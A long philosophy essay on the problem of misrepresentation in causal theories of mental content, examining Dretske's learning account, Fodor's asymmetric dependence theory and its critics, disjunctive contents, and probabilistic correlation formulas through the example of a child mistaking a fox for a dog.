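Not all of this indeterminacy helps Fodor. Suppose Clyde comes home sober one evening and fumbles with the lock because his hands are cold. Fido is wrong if his state means that Clyde is drunk or that a beating is coming, and right only if it means the sound. A theory could count Fido as mistaken without settling which of the first two contents is correct. Similarly, a wild fox at dusk would make R false whether R means "dog" or "animal that licks hands". To explain the pupil's mistake, Dretske mainly has to show that R doesn't mean "thing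 that looks like a dog".

### Learning more than one sign

Dretske had already worked on this problem in 1986, using the example of some marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this makes them swim downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to lure them up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. In this case the magnetosomes misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they are correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

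On Millikan's approach, the magnetosomes direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not towards the north, as the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain. Dretske wasn't convinced by this sort of answer. He agreed that the magnetosomes help the bacteria avoid oxygen, but said they do so by indicating the direction of the magnetic field. He concluded that creatures this simple have no clear capacity to misrepresent anything.

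Dretske thought that creatures capable of learning have this capacity, because they can learn to recognise the same thing by different signs. Suppose that at first only the sight of a dog causes R. The learner then discovers that dogs bark, and barking begins to cause R too, as the jingle of a lead does later. R has been correlated with dogs throughout, but not with any one sight or sound. According to Dretske, R can only have the function of indicating something with which it has been correlated throughout, so R means dog and not any particular look or sound.

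Slater objects that "constant" (Dretske's term is "time-invariant") has two readings. On one reading, a sign fails to be constant if the creature *could* have learned other signs. Slater imagines a creature with such a sheltered life that only one kind of stimulus has ever caused its state R, though it would have learned other signs in a richer environment. She doubts that this possibility prevents R from having the function of indicating the one kind of stimulus that actually caused it. It would also be inconsistent of Dretske to count signs the creature never met, since he lets only the actual behaviour of squirrels determine what a doorbell means.

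On the other reading, the signs must actually have changed, so a capacity to learn isn't enough, and the sheltered creature's R might still mean only the one stimulus. This is less of a problem for the pupil, because most children do learn to recognise dogs in several ways. But a critic could still say that her R means "anything with one of these looks or sounds", listing the ones she has learned so far, and that list hasn't changed since she learned the last of them.

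Slater also argues that Dretske idealizes the learner. He assumes that whatever comes to cause R through learning is a real sign of dogs, and she calls a creature that learns only in this way a "Perfect Learner". Real animals develop aversions to harmless foods that merely taste unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone. If a child can learn to respond to false signs of dogs as well as real ones, then dogs need not have accompanied R throughout learning. Dretske could say that the signs were real within the child's experience, but if "experience" means how the child represents the world, he is relying on the representation that he set out to explain.

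The fox fooled the pupil because at dusk it had the same brownish shape and tail that she had learned to recognise in dogs, so she didn't need to have learned any false signs. On Dretske's account, whether that shape is a real sign of a dog depends on how many foxes live in the neighbourhood.

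## The view that some causal laws depend on others

On Fodor's own theory, what R means doesn't depend on how many foxes are in the neighbourhood or when training ended. He accepts that a fox at dusk would have caused an R during training, and that it is a law that foxes at dusk cause Rs. But he holds that this law depends on the law that dogs cause Rs. Foxes cause Rs only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause Rs if foxes stopped. So on his theory R means dog, and an R caused by a fox is false.

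Fodor published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990). He calls the relation between the two laws asymmetric dependence. It is meant to rank the law about dogs above the law about foxes, which the crude causal formula could not do.

### The conditions

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the 1990 version as four conditions. Applied to the pupil, they imply that R means dog if:

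1. It is a law that dogs cause Rs.
2. Dogs have actually caused some Rs.
3. If anything other than dogs actually causes Rs, its causing them depends asymmetrically on dogs' causing them.
4. Something other than a dog has actually caused some Rs.

To spell out the third condition, let L(X) stand for "it is a law that Xs cause Rs". L(fox) depends asymmetrically on L(dog) when both of these are true:

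- If L(dog) did not hold, L(fox) would not hold either.
- If L(fox) did not hold, L(dog) could still hold.

Fodor also requires the dependence to hold at a single time. Pavlov's bell made a dog salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. Similarly, a child might learn to recognise dogs by looking at foxes in a picture book. Her dog law would then exist only because of an earlier fox law, but nobody would conclude that her representation means fox. The test is therefore whether the fox law would fail now if the dog law failed now, however the child acquired either law.

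The fourth condition stops the theory from implying that content is everywhere. If only fires caused smoke, the third condition would have no other causes to apply to, and without the fourth condition smoke would mean fire in the sense that allows for falsehood. Thoughts, unlike smoke in this example, have many kinds of cause. A dog, a fox, a lead hanging in the hall and a question about Fido can all cause an R, and Fodor holds that R means dog in every case.

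Dependence alone doesn't make an R false. The law about spaniels also depends on the law about dogs, because the pupil could stop responding to spaniels and still respond to terriers. But an R caused by a spaniel is true, since a spaniel is a dog. The dependence determines R's content, and a particular R is true if the animal fits that content.

The conditions are meant only to be sufficient, so a representation that fails them might still have content for some other reason. This matters for several of the objections.

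### Breaking one law at a time

Suppose that dogs stop causing Rs because the pupil's brain no longer responds to a brownish shape with a tail. The fox at dusk caused an R by presenting much the same shape, so foxes stop causing Rs too. If the pupil instead learns to recognise a fox by its narrow muzzle and thick brush, foxes stop causing Rs but dogs still cause them.

The same test distinguishes the meaning dog from the meaning dog-or-fox. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the law that dogs or foxes cause Rs fails if dogs stop causing them. But that law can also fail because foxes stop causing Rs, and then the law that dogs cause Rs still holds. So the wider law depends on the narrower one, and R means dog.

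Fodor can therefore treat merely possible causes simply. The fox that never came on the Thursday falls under the same law as the one that came weeks later. The counterfactual he used against Dretske is still true, but it describes a mistake that the pupil would have made. Dogs in Peru, which she has also never met, fall under the law that fixes R's content, so R is true of them. Fodor can still use laws to extend R's content to things the pupil has never met, without including everything that some law connects to R.

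However, the dog law can also fail while the fox law still holds. Suppose the pupil stays the same and all dogs become bright green and lose their tails. They no longer cause Rs, but a fox at dusk still does, because it still has the shape her brain responds to.

Ned Block raised a similar difficulty for Fodor. The string of letters "cow" might have meant tree, and then trees would have caused people to produce it although cows didn't. Mariano reports Fodor's reply that other things must be equal. They aren't in Block's case, which breaks the law about cows and also adds a new one about trees. Fodor then restated the requirement in terms of possible worlds. For R, there must be a world where only dogs cause Rs, and it must be nearer to the actual world than any where other things cause Rs and dogs don't.

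The world with green dogs is of the latter sort, so Fodor has to place it further away than a world where the pupil takes nothing else for a dog. Making every dog green is a large change, but so is making a person infallible about dogs. The theory needs a way to measure which change is larger.

Mariano thinks that Fodor's reply to Block begs the question, because the actual world already contains independent causes. Someone might remember a tree with the letters "cow" carved into its bark, and seeing the tree would then bring those letters to mind whether or not cows did. The letters also occur in "cowage", the name of a plant. These examples are a bigger problem for a theory about printed words than for one about R, since thinking of a row of letters isn't the same as thinking of a cow, although brain states can have independent causes too.

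### Causes that actually occurred

The word "actually" in the third condition limits which stray causes matter. The Encyclopedia reports an objection from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa (1994) that a well-placed electrode could produce an R whether or not dogs could. If every possible cause had to depend on dogs, R would fail the test. With "actually" in the condition, an electrode that nobody has ever used on the pupil doesn't count.

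The Encyclopedia concludes that representations would rarely or never satisfy the condition. This seems too strong, because few people ever have electrodes in their brains. Still, one minute with an electrode in a laboratory would be enough to make R fail the condition, and it is hard to believe that this could have such an effect on what the pupil thinks about dogs for the rest of her life. Tumours and chance firings of neurons may also cause Rs without dogs playing any part.

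The Encyclopedia's statement of the theory includes "actually" in the third condition but leaves out the second condition, that dogs have caused some Rs. To compare the versions, consider a person on Earth whose concept of water, W, has only ever been caused by H2O. Suppose she could never tell H2O from XYZ, so neither would stop causing Ws unless the other did.

| Version of the theory | Does W pass as meaning H2O? | Does W pass as meaning XYZ? |
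|---|---|---|
| Possible causes count throughout | No, because XYZ would cause Ws and the two laws depend on each other | No, for the same reason |
| Only actual causes have to depend on the basic law | Yes, because XYZ has caused no Ws | No, because H2O actually causes Ws and doesn't depend on XYZ asymmetrically |
| As above, and the thing represented must have caused some Ws | Yes | No, because XYZ also fails the added requirement |

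The added requirement changes nothing for this person, but it does matter for the duplicate that lightning created in the swamp. Nothing has yet caused an R in her, so her R can't meet a condition about actual causes. It therefore doesn't qualify as meaning dog, fox, or anything else that would lawfully cause it, though it would qualify as meaning all of them without the requirement. Her R could soon qualify as meaning dog if a terrier caused it, and unlike Prinz's incipient cause, the terrier wouldn't have to be the first thing to trigger R.

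Fodor adopted the requirement to avoid verificationism, here the view that two things can differ in meaning for a thinker only if she could tell them apart. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* (1991) quotes his reasoning. A theory based on laws alone can distinguish two concepts only if different laws control them, which requires some possible circumstance that would cause one and not the other. On such a theory, a person who could never respond differently to H2O and XYZ couldn't have a concept of just one of them. Fodor's remedy was to "let the actual histories of tokenings count too", so that XYZ can't be part of what W means if it has never caused a W.

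The remedy creates a problem for concepts of things that don't exist. A theory based on laws alone allows a simple concept of a unicorn, because it can be a law that unicorns would cause a certain representation even though there are none. The added requirement rules this out, so the concept would have to be complex, perhaps made up of concepts of a horse and a horn. That is plausible enough for unicorns, but Boghossian sees no reason to think that every concept of something nonexistent has parts.

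By 1994, in *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor had dropped the requirement. He argued that cases like XYZ are contrary to the laws of nature, so a theory of content needn't accommodate them. He also held that actual history doesn't determine content, except in demonstrative thoughts, such as the thought that *that* is a dog. Everywhere else, he wrote, "it's the counterfactuals that count". *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes the book as holding that content consists only of causal or nomic relations.

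The change also lets the duplicate created by lightning think about dogs from the start. But it removes Fodor's protection against look-alikes that the laws of nature do allow. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, finds that three important challenges to the theory remain after all the modifications.

### Jadeite and nephrite

Two substances that people confuse can both be found on Earth. Jade, for example, can be either jadeite or nephrite, and at one time nobody could tell the two apart chemically. Suppose a collector of that time had a representation J, which both minerals caused. The Encyclopedia asks what J could mean under Fodor's conditions.

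Jadeite and nephrite both cause Js, and the collector can't tell them apart, so if either stopped causing Js, the other would too. Because this dependence is symmetric, J can't mean jadeite or nephrite. According to the Encyclopedia, it can't mean jade in general either, because the law about jade would fail along with the law about either mineral. So the theory gives J no content, although the collector surely had thoughts about jade.

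A defender could reply that the minerals were indistinguishable only with the methods of the day. With better tests, the collector could keep applying J to jadeite but not to nephrite, or the other way round, so neither law would depend on the other. This explains why J means neither mineral alone, but the defender also has to show that J meets the theory's condition for meaning jade.

Whether J passes as meaning jade depends on when the law about jade counts as broken. If that law fails as soon as one mineral stops causing Js, J can't mean jade, because jadeite could go on causing Js after the law about jade had failed. If the law fails only when both minerals stop, J passes. But under the same rule, the law about dogs or foxes would fail only when both animals stopped causing Rs, which is what happens when dogs stop. That law and the law about dogs would therefore fail together, so R would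 no longer pass as meaning dog.

Fodor could treat the cases differently by saying that stones cause Js by being jade, while nothing causes an R by being a dog-or-fox. His third condition does concern things that cause Rs *as* things of a certain kind. But he would then have to explain that difference, as Prinz had to, and with that explanation he would have little need for the dependence between laws.

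### What comes between a dog and R

A dog causes an R only through some pattern of light, sound or smell that reaches the learner. Suppose, unrealistically, that there is just one such pattern, on the retina. If the pattern stopped causing Rs, dogs would stop causing them too. But if dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing Rs, and the pattern would still cause an R whenever it occurred. The law about dogs therefore depends asymmetrically on the law about the pattern, so on this view R means the pattern.

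Fodor answers, in a passage Boghossian quotes, that there is no such single pattern. Someone with suitable beliefs can recognise a cow from the slightest glimpse or whiff, so almost any stimulation might lead from a cow to the thought of one. At the sensory end, the law about cows could therefore depend only on an endless list of patterns. Fodor denies that a simple representation can express an open-ended disjunction. Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

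According to the Encyclopedia, bringing in more patterns changes the problem without solving it. If the pupil stopped responding to the look of a dog, its bark would still cause Rs, so the law about dogs doesn't depend on the law about that look. But the law about the look doesn't depend on the law about dogs either, because it could still hold if dogs changed. That leaves no law on which all the others depend, so the theory gives R no content.

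One could require the basic cause to be at a distance from the learner, as Boghossian does for the sake of argument. Distance is physical, so this requirement can be stated without mentioning meaning. But light reflected from a spaniel is also outside the learner's body, so a theorist needs a reason to count the spaniel as the basic cause rather than the light a foot in front of her eyes.

### Worlds without mistakes

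Fodor criticised Dretske and others for relying on situations in which only the right things cause a symbol. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory relies on such situations too.

Suppose there were nearby worlds where only dogs and foxes cause Rs, and others where only dogs and wolves do, but none where dogs alone do. Dogs cause Rs in all of these worlds, but that would not show that dogs are basic, because the basic cause could equally well be a combination, dogs with foxes or dogs with wolves. To show that the other laws depend on the law about dogs in particular, Fodor needs a world in which that law holds by itself. According to Boghossian, the theory then amounts to the claim that R means whatever causes it in the nearest world where it has only one kind of cause.

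Fodor replied that his error-free worlds violate psychological laws that actually hold, such as the law that foxes at dusk cause Rs. These worlds are therefore contrary to the laws of nature, whereas Dretske needs lessons that could really take place. Boghossian accepts this difference but argues that it doesn't help.

He asks us to imagine a substance, ABC, that differs in kind from water but behaves differently only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole. Nobody could survive there long enough to take a measurement. In every situation that a person could reach, ABC would cause that person's W whenever H2O would. So, on a theory based on laws alone, W means H2O-or-ABC. But a word for a natural kind refers to whatever kind most of the local samples belong to, and all of the samples are H2O, so ABC isn't water even though people could never discover the difference.

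If ABC exists only on Pluto, Fodor's requirement about actual causes excludes it. Boghossian therefore imagines traces of ABC in our lakes and rivers, where it has caused a few Ws. ABC is now an impurity, like iron pyrites in a collection of gold, and intuitively W still doesn't mean ABC. But the requirement no longer excludes ABC, because it is one of W's actual causes.

Fodor's 1990 conditions bring back something he disliked in Dretske's proposal, because what R means again depends on whether a stimulus was ever presented, at least for perfect look-alikes. Suppose there is a kind of animal that the pupil could not tell from a dog in any circumstances she could reach. If no such animal has ever caused an R, the conditions let R mean dog, and the first one to appear would seem to cause a mistake. But once one has caused an R, R can mean dog only if these animals' causing Rs depends asymmetrically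 on dogs' causing them, which it doesn't. Fodor thought that the remaining verificationism was harmless, since a thinker now has to distinguish dogs only from the other things that actually cause her Rs. That is more plausible for foxes than for an animal that nobody could tell from a dog.

Boghossian also uses Fodor's answer about sensory patterns to argue against him. If a person's beliefs can lead her from almost any glimpse to the thought of a cow, they can also lead her to that thought from almost anything that isn't a cow. In his example, someone in Australia sees a currawong, believes that there are no currawongs in Australia, and concludes that it is a magpie. She might also conclude this because she believes whatever the Pope says, and the Pope says that it is a magpie. A situation in which only magpies could cause the thought of a magpie would have to exclude every belief of this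 sort, and there are endlessly many.

He concludes that nobody could ever show that a situation was free of them. To show that a belief is absent, we have to know what is necessary for having a belief with that content, and a theory that gives only sufficient conditions for content doesn't provide this. Even a theory that also gave necessary conditions would leave an infinite list of beliefs to check. This objection seems less serious than the argument about ABC, because a condition can hold even if nobody can show that it does. Fodor also picks out his error-free world by its relation to other worlds, so he doesn't have to list the beliefs that are missing from it.

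But he does have to say which world is nearest. For water, he argues that a world where people could tell XYZ from H2O and applied W only to H2O would be nearer than one where they applied it only to XYZ. People in both worlds would need better powers of detection, but in the XYZ world they would also have to lose their disposition to apply W only to liquids of the same kind as the local samples.

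Boghossian replies that the powers of detection might require changes of different sizes. A tiny alteration to the tissue in people's nostrils might make XYZ smell foul, while making H2O infallibly detectable might mean rebuilding much of their bodies. In that case, the world where W applies only to XYZ requires one small physical change and a change in people's intentions, while the world where W applies only to H2O requires an enormous physical change. Fodor needs the second world to be nearer. He could make it nearer by giving the change in intentions a great deal of weight, but a naturalistic theory can't measure distance by reference to intentions.

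The comparison is easier for the fox, since people do learn to tell foxes from dogs without needing new sense organs. But Fodor's condition requires a world where only dogs cause Rs, so the learner would also have to avoid producing Rs in response to wolves, papier-mâché dogs and remarks about Fido.

### Putnam's doubts about the counterfactuals

In *A Theory of Reference*, Hilary Putnam questions whether the dependence is asymmetric. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor's theory requires this to depend on the fact that cats themselves make people say it. Putnam grants that it does, but suggests that the smallest change that would stop the pictures from having this effect may be for most people not to know what cats look like. Then cats would no longer make them say "cat" either, so the dependence would run both ways.

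Putnam himself offers Fodor a reply. The law might be only that cats *sometimes* cause people to say "cat". That law would hold even if most people had no idea what cats look like, because some biologists would know, and cats would sometimes cause them to say "cat".

People who pretend to be soldiers are a harder case. They cause others to say "soldier", and Fodor needs it to be true that real soldiers would still do so if pretenders didn't. But as long as "soldier" means soldier, someone who claims to be one will generally cause others to use the word. Putnam suggests that in the nearest world where pretenders didn't have this effect, the word would mean something else, so real soldiers wouldn't have the effect either. Fodor could appeal to people who are never fooled by pretenders, but they would need extraordinary abilities.

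The fox avoids this difficulty because it isn't trying to pass for a dog and doesn't change as the pupil learns. Someone pretending to be a soldier adapts to whatever people look for in one, so even people with better eyesight can still mistake him for a soldier. Putnam's example therefore shows that some mistakes can't be eliminated without losing correct uses too, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong about ordinary mistakes.

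Putnam also imagines half a dozen "superbillionaires", each worth at least a hundred billion dollars, who hide how rich they are and never use the word. None of them has ever caused anyone to say it, yet it refers to them. This counts against the requirement that some of the things represented must be actual causes. But Putnam is looking for necessary and sufficient conditions, and Fodor claimed to give only sufficient ones, so Fodor can leave defined words to another theory. Putnam objects that one can't tell which words have definitions without interpreting the language first.

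A further worry is that Fodor has to use a selective notion of a cause. People use such a notion when they say that a stuck valve, rather than the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot, caused a pressure cooker to explode, though both contributed. If everything that contributed counted as a cause, the blood supply to the pupil's brain would be a cause of every R. Dogs couldn't cause Rs without that blood supply, but it would still contribute to any other Rs if dogs stopped causing them, so the dependence would run in the wrong direction.

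According to Putnam, what people select as the cause depends on their interests, and they can't be interested in something unless they can already think about it. On his view, the truth of a counterfactual likewise depends on what a speaker could reasonably have meant. Fodor can answer that geologists talk about causes without explaining anyone's thoughts. If Putnam is right, the problem affects Dretske's account of learning and the actual-history view as well as asymmetric dependence, because all three select causes from a background in the same way.

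### Whether R already means dog

Several critics have charged Fodor with assuming what he set out to explain. The Encyclopedia lists William Seager (1993), Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995) and Gibson (1996). They argue that R is a chemical event in some neurons, which many things ought to be able to produce independently, so it is unclear why foxes should be able to produce it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that R means dog and the pupil takes foxes for dogs. On that explanation, the dependence exists because of what R means, so it can't also be what gives R its meaning.

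Fodor's remarks about water suggest a reply. He admits that an intention keeps people's use of "water" tied to H2O, but says he can count it among the things that would have to change without mentioning that it is an intention. Similarly, he could describe the dependence between the laws about foxes and dogs without mentioning meaning, whatever is responsible for that dependence.

This satisfies the rule that a theory of content can't use words like "means", but it might not explain anything. If a register of marriages never contains errors, being listed in it is a sufficient condition for being married, and one that is easy to check. But the listing doesn't explain why a couple are married, since they are listed because they married. Similarly, if the dependence exists because of what R means, Fodor's conditions could be a reliable test of meaning without explaining it.

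He has a better answer for the fox, because it looks like a dog at dusk, which explains its effect on the pupil without mentioning meaning. But this explanation makes both laws depend on her response to the shape. The fox would still cause Rs if the dogs turned green, and the explanation gives no reason to rank the dog above the fox.

A defender could look instead at what happens after R occurs. R goes away when the pupil walks up to a fox but stays when she walks up to a dog. After enough closer looks, she might stop producing Rs at foxes altogether, while dogs would go on causing them. That difference is physical, and one can describe it without saying what R means. It would distinguish dogs from foxes, but not from an animal that kept causing R however closely she looked.

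## The view that the content is disjunctive after all

If an animal kept causing R however closely the pupil looked, one could say that R is about that animal too. She could never discover a mistake, and a collector who can't tell jadeite from nephrite doesn't seem to be wrong about either. A bolder view treats the fox the same way. It holds that causal laws connect both dogs and foxes to R, so R means dog-or-fox and the R at dusk was true.

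This view needs no training period, record of actual causes, functions or ranking of laws. But it implies that the apparent mistake the other theories were meant to explain is not a mistake. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how many other apparent mistakes it also counts as correct.

### How Fodor's 1984 essay ends

Near the start of the essay, Fodor says that false belief is impossible "in a certain sense", and that this may be easier to accept than it sounds. He ends by appealing to natural functions, which are functions that nobody intended, rather than by accepting that R means dog-or-fox. Suppose a mechanism in the pupil's brain has the function of producing Rs when, and only when, dogs are there. While it works as it should, dogs cause all her Rs, so every R is true, which means an R can be false only if something has gone wrong.

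So false belief is impossible only in normal circumstances. R can still mean dog, and a fox at dusk can still cause a false R, provided that dusk isn't normal in the relevant sense.

Fodor thinks that normal circumstances for forming beliefs have to be the best ones for finding things out. He can't say that the mind's function is to produce true beliefs, because a theory of content has to explain truth. He has to describe the function by the beliefs people would form in the best circumstances, which commits him to saying that those beliefs are true. He recognises this as verificationism, in the sense that truth is what people would believe in ideal conditions, and asks whether it is "simply too shameful for words".

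He gives three reasons for tolerating verificationism. First, any naturalistic theory of content has to describe, without using words like "true", some circumstances in which a belief must be true, and verificationism adds only that these circumstances are good for gathering evidence. Second, verificationism doesn't imply that the world depends on anyone's mind. Third, it allows beliefs to be true because they correspond to how things are. He concludes that if a workable theory requires that there be no error in normal circumstances, we should simply accept that.

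The point about naturalistic theories is persuasive, since Dretske's learning period and the error-free worlds of Fodor's later theory are both circumstances of this kind. But it only supports the claim that errors occur only in bad conditions, which is much weaker than the claim that R means dog-or-fox.

Fodor mentions the disjunctive option in a note about a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with the temperature of the air and with the warmth of his body, but its function isn't to measure either. On the disjunctive option, the coin would represent some combination of the two, so it would never misrepresent anything. That hardly matters for a coin, but it is a problem for an account of people's thoughts about dogs, which are sometimes mistaken.

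### Twins in a wood

In *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, Aydede (1997) defends contents that really are disjunctive. He argues that a theory based purely on present laws, such as Fodor's, can't avoid them.

Aydede imagines two communities in different parts of a wood, long before modern chemistry. One has only H2O and the other has only XYZ, which he assumes the laws of nature allow. Nobody can travel between them. Smith lives in the community with H2O, and his exact duplicate, twin-Smith, lives in the other. Each would apply the same inner representation, W, to either liquid. Philosophers usually say that Smith's W means H2O and twin-Smith's means XYZ. Aydede asks what could make this true on Fodor's theory, since the two men would respond to everything in the same way.

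Aydede finds two answers in Fodor. One is that XYZ matters to what Smith means only if Smith *really* could come across it. If the nearest XYZ is too far away to reach in a lifetime, his W means just H2O, but if he has missed it by accident, his W is disjunctive. Aydede asks what to say if there is a passable route through the mountains but a taboo stops anyone from using it, or if people could make the journey twenty generations later. He expects any rule for such cases to be arbitrary. Dretske had the same difficulty over how far away the H2O was.

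Fodor's other answer is that in nearby worlds where people can tell the liquids apart, Smith applies W only to H2O. Aydede replies that in those worlds Smith has learned some chemistry, so his dispositions have changed. The question was which of his *present* responses depends on the other. As long as he stays as he is, neither liquid can stop causing Ws unless the other does. Aydede concludes that W means H2O-or-XYZ for both men until they learn to tell the liquids apart, when the content of W changes.

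To show that W means the disjunction, Aydede needs a further principle, such as Fodor's assumption about the best correlation. As with jade, the fact that the two laws depend on each other shows only that W doesn't mean one liquid rather than the other.

He gives good reasons for welcoming the result. Smith and twin-Smith behave alike, and shared content could help explain why. On this view, the duplicate that lightning created would also have thoughts.

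Aydede thinks W has other content as well, because what a state carries information about depends on which conditions one holds fixed. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria carry information about magnetic north, and also about where there is little oxygen if the bacteria stay in the northern hemisphere. Similarly, W carries information about H2O-or-XYZ if one holds only Smith fixed, and about H2O if one also holds his part of the wood fixed. Aydede suggests using the wider content to explain behaviour and the narrower one to explain how people find their way around the world they live in.

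However, this doesn't show that R means dog-or-fox. Aydede's disjunctions cover only things a thinker can't tell apart. They needn't include vodka in a clear glass, even though it might occasionally cause a W, and he says such errors need a separate account. The pupil can tell a fox from a dog at noon, so for her a fox at dusk is like the vodka, not like XYZ.

### Disjunctive, broad or unsettled

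Someone who says that R is disjunctive might mean that its content is dog-or-fox. Or they might mean that it has one broad content that covers both animals, such as dog-looking thing, or that nothing settles whether it means dog or dog-or-fox.

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, explain why it matters to distinguish the disjunction from the broad content. A frog that can't tell flies from pellets presumably lacks separate concepts of them, so it seems absurd to say that it thinks "fly or pellet". But it could think "dark object", which is also true of both and doesn't require those concepts. Rejecting the disjunction as absurd therefore doesn't explain how the frog could be wrong about a pellet.

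The table compares the possible contents of R in three cases. In the first, a fox at dusk causes an R. In the second, the pupil sees a fox clearly at noon and judges that it is not whatever R stands for. In the third, an electrode causes an R when no animal is present.

| What R means | R at a fox at dusk | "Not R" at a fox at noon | R caused by an electrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | False | True | False |
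| Dog-or-fox | True | False | False |
| Dog-or-fox-at-dusk | True | True | False |
| Thing that looks like a dog in the present light | True | True | False |
| Unsettled between dog and dog-or-fox | Unsettled | Unsettled | False |
| Anything that would lawfully cause R | True | True | True |

Only the last row rules out error altogether. If R means dog-or-fox, the pupil is right about the fox at dusk, when she can hardly see it, but wrong about it at noon, when she sees it well. Adding "at dusk" to the content removes the error at noon, but only by making the limits of her eyesight part of what she thinks.

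The broad content is ambiguous, because "looks like a dog" could also mean having the normal appearance of a dog. A fox at dusk doesn't have that appearance, so on this reading the R it causes is false. A good papier-mâché dog would make R true, and a barking dog dressed as a sheep would make it false. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss the parallel suggestion that an animal represents only bee-looking things. They think this might be plausible for simple creatures, but people can clearly think about bees as well.

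Fodor noted in 1984 that a representation might meet a theory's conditions for more than one content, which left open the possibility that its content is unsettled. The pupil could then still be wrong about things that every candidate content excludes. But the R at dusk would be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and that isn't what she thinks when she gets closer.

### What it would cost to accept the disjunction

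Suppose the pupil walks towards the fox, sees its muzzle and stops producing Rs. If R means dog-or-fox, it was true of the fox from a distance and is still true of it up close, so she has no reason to stop.

A defender of the disjunctive view could make the content narrower, say dog-or-distant-fox-at-dusk. Then the perceiver is right to drop R, because the fox is no longer distant. But that would make her like someone who stops thinking that it's raining because the rain has stopped, whereas she thinks she was wrong about the animal from the start. Aydede's claim that learning changes content doesn't help, because she may have learned nothing lasting, and the next distant fox could fool her again.

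Having beliefs that are always true is not clearly an advantage either. Roche and Sober compare two frogs. One has a single belief, "fly or pellet", which is never false, and it eats whatever causes it. The other has separate beliefs about flies and pellets but sometimes confuses them, and it eats only when it believes "fly". If pellets are common and harmful enough, the second frog does better because it avoids some of them. In one example, where pellets are five times as common as flies and eating one does forty times as much harm as eating a fly does good, the second frog does better even if it misidentifies 99 out of 100 flies and pellets. The comparison assumes the contents of the frogs' beliefs, so it can't show what gives the beliefs those contents, but it removes one reason for preferring contents that make every belief true.

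The disjunctive view also makes it hard for people to share a concept. Suppose the pupil's brother never takes a fox for a dog, but does sometimes take a goat for one. Then his R means dog-or-goat. If they both see the fox, and she thinks "dog" while he thinks "that's not a dog", they don't disagree. Her thought is true because the animal is a dog-or-fox, and his is true because it is neither a dog nor a goat. Probably no two people confuse exactly the same things, apart from duplicates like Smith and twin-Smith, so hardly anyone would share the concept.

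One could reply that the brother's content and the pupil's overlap, since both include dogs. But the brother's also overlaps with that of a goatherd who sometimes mistakes dogs for goats. To say that the siblings have the concept of a dog and the goatherd doesn't, one has to separate the proper causes of a representation from the others, which is the original problem.

The endless list of R's other possible causes remains a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question about Fido can make someone think of dogs without making her believe anything false. So even someone willing to give up false belief would have to explain why R isn't about that question. A defender could replace the list with a single description, "whatever would cause R in this learner". That is short enough to be a content, but it makes R true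 whenever anything causes it, so the pupil can learn nothing from R about what is in the garden.

### Whether probabilities favour the disjunction

Some theories use probabilities to choose between contents. Suppose the pupil sees 200 dogs, 100 foxes and 700 other animals. R occurs for 190 of the dogs, 10 of the foxes and none of the others. Given R, the probability that the animal is a dog is 0.95, and the probability that it is a dog or a fox is 1.

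Every dog is a dog-or-fox, so the probability of dog-or-fox given R can never be lower than the probability of dog given R. If R meant whatever is most probable given R, it could therefore never mean dog rather than dog-or-fox.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality* (2021), understand Fodor's claim that R correlates best with the disjunction in this way, but they point out that statisticians use "correlation" differently. The usual coefficient is positive only if one thing makes the other more probable, and it can be lower for a disjunction than for one of its parts. For the pupil, the coefficient is about 0.94 for dogs and 0.76 for dogs-or-foxes, so R correlates better with dogs in this sense.

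Roche and Sober give a range of formulas a very weak test, which a formula passes if there are *any* probabilities on which it selects X over the disjunction X-or-Y. The table gives their results and adds what each formula implies for the pupil if the only candidates are dog, fox and dog-or-fox.

| R means X if and only if | Can exclude the disjunction? | Content of the pupil's R |
|---|---|---|
| P(X given R) = 1 | No | Dog-or-fox |
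| P(R given X) = 1 | Yes | None of the three |
| P(X given R) is greater than P(X) | Yes | Both dog and dog-or-fox |
| P(X given R) is higher than for any rival | No | Dog-or-fox |
| P(R given X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | Dog |
| P(X given R) − P(X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | Dog |
| P(R given X) − P(R) is higher than for any rival | Yes | Dog |
| X's correlation coefficient with R is higher than any rival's | Yes | Dog |

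Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) say in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever it positively correlates with. They are right, because R can make a dog more probable without making it certain. But in the pupil's case R also makes a dog-or-fox more probable, so a theory can allow for error without ruling out the disjunctive content.

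The formula that subtracts P(X) from P(X given R) is of limited help because its result depends on which occasions are counted. The rise for dog-or-fox is the sum of the rises for dog and for fox, so the formula favours dog only if R makes a fox less probable. Among the 1,000 sightings, R lowers that probability from 0.10 to 0.05. If one also counts 9,000 occasions when no animal was about, the probability of a fox starts at only 0.01, R raises it, and the formula now gives R the content dog-or-fox. The pupil and the animals are the same in both cases, so counting the extra occasions can't be a good reason for R's content to change.

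Usher's theory, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), avoids this particular problem. As Artiga and Sebastián set it out, R represents S if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. P(R given S) > P(R given T), for every other thing T.
2. P(S given R) > P(S given Q), for every other representation Q.

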